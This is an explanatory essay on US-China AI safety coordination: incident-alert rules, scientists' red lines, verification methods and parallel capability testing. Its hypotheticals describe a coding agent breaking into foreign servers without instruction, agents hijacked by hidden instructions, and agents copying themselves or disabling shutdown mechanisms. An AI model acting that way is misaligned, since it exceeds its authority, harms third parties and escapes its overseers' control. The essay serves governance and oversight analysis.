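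Suppose an American company is testing a coding agent overnight. The agent finds a route to the internet and enters the servers of a shipping company in Shanghai. The developer notices at eight the next morning, shuts the agent down and tells the US government at noon. Meanwhile, the shipping company's security staff have seen a very fast intruder using an American IP address and suspect an intelligence agency.

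Under the draft rule, Washington has until noon the following day to send its alert. The alert would give the time of the break-in, the addresses the agent used, and when the developer shut it down. Chinese investigators could compare these details with the shipping company's records. If the intrusion stopped when the Americans said it did, that would support their account, though it wouldn't prove that nobody had ordered the break-in.

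The weakest point in this example is its reliance on the developer to call the government. The federal guidance is voluntary, and California's reporting law may not cover a break-in that injures nobody. If the developer didn't report the break-in, the 24-hour period would never start. Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacked private-sector involvement. For the rule to work reliably, each country would need to impose a matching duty on companies to report such break-ins to their own government.

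If the target were a shipping company in Los Angeles or a system in Australia, Washington would not have to send an alert once the agent had stopped. The governments could cover these cases by dropping the last condition, but they would then have to tell a rival about every domestic break-in of this kind. If an outsider had hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, the American guidance would not treat the event primarily as a control incident. The draft would cover it, because the operator did not give the instructions and the attack would look the same to the victim.

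The rule doesn't cover a government's own hacking, because in that case the operator does give the instruction. This exclusion is probably necessary, since neither country would agree to announce its espionage. But it means a government could disguise an operation as an accident. That claim might be believable once, but not after a series of accidents that all reached defence ministries.

### Red lines proposed by scientists

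An alert rule tells a government when to call, but it doesn't forbid anything. Scientists from both countries have proposed limits that would. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, agreed that no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
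- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

The list shows that experts from rival countries can agree on which dangers matter, and it overlaps heavily with the later Shanghai red lines. But "substantially" and "serious" are as imprecise as the Seoul ministers' "meaningfully". The list also mixes limits on what a model does, such as the one on power, with limits on what it is able to do, such as the one on copying. Current models may already cross the limit on cyberattacks. OpenAI's Astra has turned unknown flaws in well-defended software into working attacks, though whether it could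 cause serious losses by itself also depends on the defenders.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, focused more on the process than on what the red lines should be. More than 200 prominent signatories urged governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. That now looks very unlikely. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

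His objection to global rules doesn't seem to rule out agreements with China alone. The understanding on military operations is the closest thing to a red line the two presidents have accepted, although it limits how AI is used rather than its capabilities. Its wording is as open to interpretation as the scientists'. Someone would have to decide which operations are "major" and whether approving a machine's plan in ten seconds counts as involvement. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

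Each country would also want evidence that the other was keeping to a limit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the two countries could cooperate on such checks, and how broad goals can become concrete claims that someone can verify. For example, "This version of the model failed all 30 attempts at this test" is much closer to a verifiable claim than "Our models are safe."

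Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to checking, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. For a hacking test, oversight might mean foreign inspectors watching it, proof might mean a mathematical demonstration that the tested model is the one the company released, and infrastructure might mean hardware that records what a data centre runs. These approaches vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues call for more research and testing before governments choose among them. The first shared limits should therefore be ones that existing methods can check.

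### Obstacles and replies

Governments often want to keep the most important tests secret. A Chinese official who saw the questions in an American biological weapons test might learn which steps American experts consider hardest, and the reverse is also true. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a possible solution, in which the two countries would build a data centre that both had verified, install special-purpose hardware, and run computations there without exposing private data. In principle, one country could then test the other's model without either seeing the other's secrets. But this won't be usable soon, because the countries would first have to build the facility and trust its equipment. For now, secrecy is a good reason to leave biological tests off the first list.

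The United States also keeps its own hacking threshold secret. American negotiators can hardly ask China to disclose when it considers a model dangerous while refusing to disclose the same about their own threshold. They could publish a description of the threshold without the test questions, or choose a rule that doesn't depend on the threshold. The draft alert rule is of the second kind, because an official can apply it without knowing how the NSA classifies the model.

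Export controls are harder to separate from safety. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American negotiators kept them out of the September talks. But the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's state framework counts such restrictions themselves as an AI risk. A Chinese developer that reported its training compute would also help Washington judge how well the restrictions were working. A first agreement would therefore have a better chance if it didn't mention compute.

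Each side also suspects the other's motives. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by training on their output, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. Shortly before a technology summit in Wuzhen in early November, the American government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products (People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026)). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that Beijing sees America's "zero sum" approach as the main problem.

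Sun replies that an alert system doesn't require strategic trust, only for both countries to acknowledge that they are vulnerable. This is convincing for an accident that neither side wanted, since a false alarm could hurt both, but less so for capability tests, because a company or government may gain from hiding a strong result. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical information that doesn't expose sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could slow even that.

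The choice of officials could also cause trouble. Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng have led talks closely tied to trade, and a trade negotiator is unlikely to know whether a test should allow 30 million tokens or 100 million. Each delegation would need people who run the tests, or the mismatch at Geneva could happen again.

### Definitions first or tests first

The two governments could first agree on a one-page list of definitions and then exchange results. The list could start with the draft alert rule and add cases in which an agent copies itself to an outside computer or disables a shutdown mechanism. To test the wording before a real emergency, the two sides could send each other descriptions of invented incidents and compare which ones each would report. If the Americans would report eight of ten and the Chinese three, the wording would need work.

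Exchanging capability results would be harder under this sequence, because laboratories using different tools and budgets could suspect each other of cheating even if both complied in good faith.

Under the other sequence, laboratories would test the same open-weight model in parallel and define the danger afterwards. This fits what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "AI safety in parallel", in which information channels help each country strengthen its own safety work. It could run as follows:

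1. The two sides pick a model whose weights are already public. One from a third country, such as France's Mistral, would keep national pride out of it.
2. They choose public tasks, such as the Cybench hacking problems, so that nobody has to reveal a secret test.
3. They fix the tools, token limit, scoring rules and number of attempts.
4. Each laboratory runs the tests without seeing the other's results, and both release their full records on the same day.
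5. They trace any differences, rerun the tests where necessary, and only then discuss what score should count as dangerous.

Neither side can gain much by lying about a model that anyone can retest. But a public model may be well behind the secret ones that worry governments most. The exercise could also take months, and it wouldn't settle when to use the incident channel in the meantime.

The Cold War offers a precedent that combines both sequences. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for checking nuclear tests. The two governments had agreed by treaty in 1974 to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years about how to measure an explosion. In 1988, each side measured a blast at the other's test site. Both governments were willing to rely on the limit only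 after this joint measurement, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

The United States and China could start with a definition when they write a rule about incidents, because officials can recognise a break-in without agreeing on how to score a model. For a capability threshold, they should start with parallel tests, since the threshold's meaning depends on how testers run the tests.

| Possible shared threshold | Where to start | What is still missing |
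|---|---|---|
| Agent enters an outside system without instruction | Definition | A duty on companies to tell their government |
| Agent copies itself to an outside computer | Definition | Agreement on whether a partial or failed copy counts |
| Model can carry out a whole cyberattack alone | Parallel tests on an open-weight model | A common test, and a rule for results that may be due to chance |
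| Model helps a novice make a biological weapon | Exchange of general testing methods | A safe way to compare secret tests |

The first two rows require no secret information and no agreement on chips, so the two governments could take them up in Miami. The third could follow within a year if laboratories on both sides were allowed to exchange full records. The last will probably have to wait for better verification methods, even though the two governments' interests may be closest on that danger.
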